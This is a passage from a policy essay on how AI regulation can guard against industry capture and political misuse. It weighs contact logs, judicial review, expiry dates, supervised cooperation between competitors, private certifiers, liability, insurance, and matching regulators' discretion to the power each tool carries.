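Informal pressure is difficult to challenge when outsiders don't know about it. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost partly because they could not connect particular messages from officials to particular removals. A log of contacts between officials and companies would record who contacted whom, when, about which model or post, and what they asked for. It would also help weaken capture by showing when a company met the people writing the rules that govern it.

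The EU has something like this for lobbying. Senior members of the European Commission have to publish a log of their meetings, so Wei and colleagues could measure industry's share of them. The log let outsiders see the imbalance, though it did not reduce it.

Officials can get around a log by using the phone, and companies may share fewer warnings about attacks if they expect those warnings to become public. A law could delay publication for security matters and let an inspector general or a judge see the full record immediately. The state AI laws don't require a log, and even one with these provisions couldn't stop an official who threatens a company openly, as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission did over Jimmy Kimmel.

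### Appeals, and review of inaction

According to Moss and Carpenter, Elizabeth Magill argues that courts are a good defence against capture because judges are harder to influence than regulators and can reject poorly reasoned decisions. But courts act only after a regulator has decided, and only if someone with standing sues.

This helps companies more than the public. A developer whose model the government suspends has a reason to go to court, but a person exposed to a slightly higher risk of a pandemic may not have standing to sue. Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue over most violations. If the attorney general decides not to, whether persuaded by a developer's excuses or influenced by its campaign donations, nobody else can enforce the law against those violations.

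Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of major federal regulations also review agencies' failures to act. This would address capture that weakens regulation, which often consists of doing nothing. They think the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. But it works for the president, so it is a poor safeguard against a president who wants to punish or reward a particular AI company. A public advocate could instead petition the regulator to act. The regulator would have to answer in writing within, say, 60 days, and a court could then review the answer.

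For urgent dangers, Mowshowitz's proposal to suspend a model first and argue in court afterwards could have a time limit. If the suspension ended after ten days unless a judge extended it, a bad decision would stop the developer's sales for at most ten days.

### Expiry dates

A law can remain in force after the danger it addressed has passed, and companies that have adapted to it may defend it because newcomers have not. An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the law. Livermore and Revesz make a related argument that agencies should regularly review old rules, because a company that captured a rule would then have to keep paying to defend it.

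The same reasoning works against good rules. If a safety law expires every five years, its supporters have to win a renewal each time, and its opponents can end it just by delaying the vote. Congress gave its 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks an expiry date of September 30, 2025. Hardly anyone had argued that the law should end, but Congress didn't renew it in time, and companies lost its legal protection for about six weeks during a government shutdown.

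California and New York put no expiry date on their laws. New York's office must instead recommend changes to its law every year. Leaving out an expiry date is safer for reporting duties, which do little harm if they last too long. An expiry date makes more sense for a power to block models, because officials could do more damage with it.

### Cooperation on the record

Supervised cooperation between competitors would be safer than a broad antitrust waiver. Ball suggests that the government or a private body act as a go-between, so developers can share safety research without dealing directly with one another.

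The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplies for national emergencies, has a more detailed procedure for agreements between competitors. A federal agency can sponsor an agreement, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. A federal official attends the meetings, which are transcribed in full, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

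AI companies could use something similar to discuss attacks and safety tests. The rules should ban any discussion of prices, let smaller developers join, and require a separate decision before anyone discusses limits on the pace of AI development. The transcript would deter the companies from fixing prices and the official from making threats. But the process takes time, so it would be a poor way to warn a competitor about an attack already in progress.

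### Private regulators

Some people would rather not rely on a government agency. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that joined and met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

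Private certifiers can change their tests faster than a legislature can, and a mistake by one would not bind the whole industry. A company could also leave a certifier that tried to police its AI's political answers. But the government could still threaten a certifier's authorization, so political pressure might reach companies indirectly.

The larger problem is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but any such safeguard depends on officials who can recognize a bad certifier. The government would therefore still need much of the technical expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

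Voluntary certification could also create an entry barrier. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year and saves a large developer $50 million in expected legal claims, but would save a startup only $1 million. The large developer gets certified and the startup doesn't, so the startup has to compete without the legal protection its larger rival has.

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set safety goals and license private regulators to achieve them, and every covered company would have to hire one. This removes the unequal choice about joining. The approach works best where the government can measure results, such as accidents per million miles driven by self-driving cars.

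Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge regulators by their track records. Suppose a bad regulator leaves each developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a good one reduces this to 0.1%. If each regulator oversees three developers for five years, the bad one has an 86% chance of seeing no catastrophes and the good one has a 98.5% chance. The government would probably see two perfect records, so it would have to judge the regulators by their methods, as it would judge an auditor.

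### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits are another option. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and no agency has to decide in advance how they should do so. This approach also spares small developers from filing forms and leaves companies no regulator to capture.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. If an accident could cause $50 billion in damage but the developer is worth $10 billion, the developer can lose only a fifth of what the public loses. It may also be hard to prove which model helped an attacker. Liability also moves the lobbying to the legislature, where companies ask for immunity, as Meta did over harm to children. In 1957 Congress capped the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents because companies would not build reactors without a cap.

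Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer, unlike most auditors, has to pay for the dangers it overlooks. But an insurer whose policy has a $1 billion limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. Insurers also have little history on which to base prices, and a startup might pay more than an established company just because the insurer knows less about it.

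### No new law

Passing no new AI law is a serious option, because existing law already covers fraud, negligence and computer crime, and startups would face no new burden. FOSTA shows the risk of passing a new law, since websites closed because of it even though prosecutors hardly used it.

But companies that try to capture regulators in order to weaken the rules want exactly this result. Moss and Carpenter would remove a captured rule only if it did more harm than good, and it would be odd to assume that rules nobody has tried would do more harm than good.

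Having no AI statute has not protected developers from political pressure either, as Anthropic found over Fable 5 and in its dispute with the Pentagon. A statute with a short list of harms and a right of appeal would protect them better, provided that it also limited the use of older powers for the same purpose. Otherwise, officials could choose whichever power had the fewest safeguards.

### Matching discretion to power

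Narrow rules make it easier for companies to weaken regulation through capture, because a company can move its risky work just outside a definition. But wide discretion is easier for officials to misuse politically, since they can decide that almost anything is dangerous. It therefore makes sense to allow more discretion for powers where a wrong decision does less damage.

| Power | How much discretion | Main safeguard |
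| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing tests | Wide | Published reasons and outside technical advice |
| Demanding information | Fairly wide | A written purpose and quick access to a court |
| Changing thresholds | Moderate | Public criteria and notice before the change |
| Suspending a model | Narrow | Harms listed in the statute and automatic expiry |
| Adding new harms | None | A vote of the legislature |

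A demand for information can itself be a punishment, as when the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Media Matters. A regulator can also cause a lot of harm by choosing tests that are too easy to pass, but a bad test is fairly easy to replace once someone notices it. By contrast, a company may not recover from a long suspension, and the harm from a pandemic can't be undone.

Leaving new harms to the legislature has a serious drawback. If a model develops a dangerous ability that isn't on the list, the regulator might be unable to act while legislators debate. A temporary power could let the regulator act against an unlisted danger of mass death for 30 days. The power would then expire unless the legislature had voted to extend it. Officials could still misuse the power during those 30 days, so it should exclude harms that depend on persuading people, however serious they are.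 The regulator then couldn't use it against a model that manipulates millions of voters, so a legislature that worries more about manipulation than censorship might reasonably include those harms.
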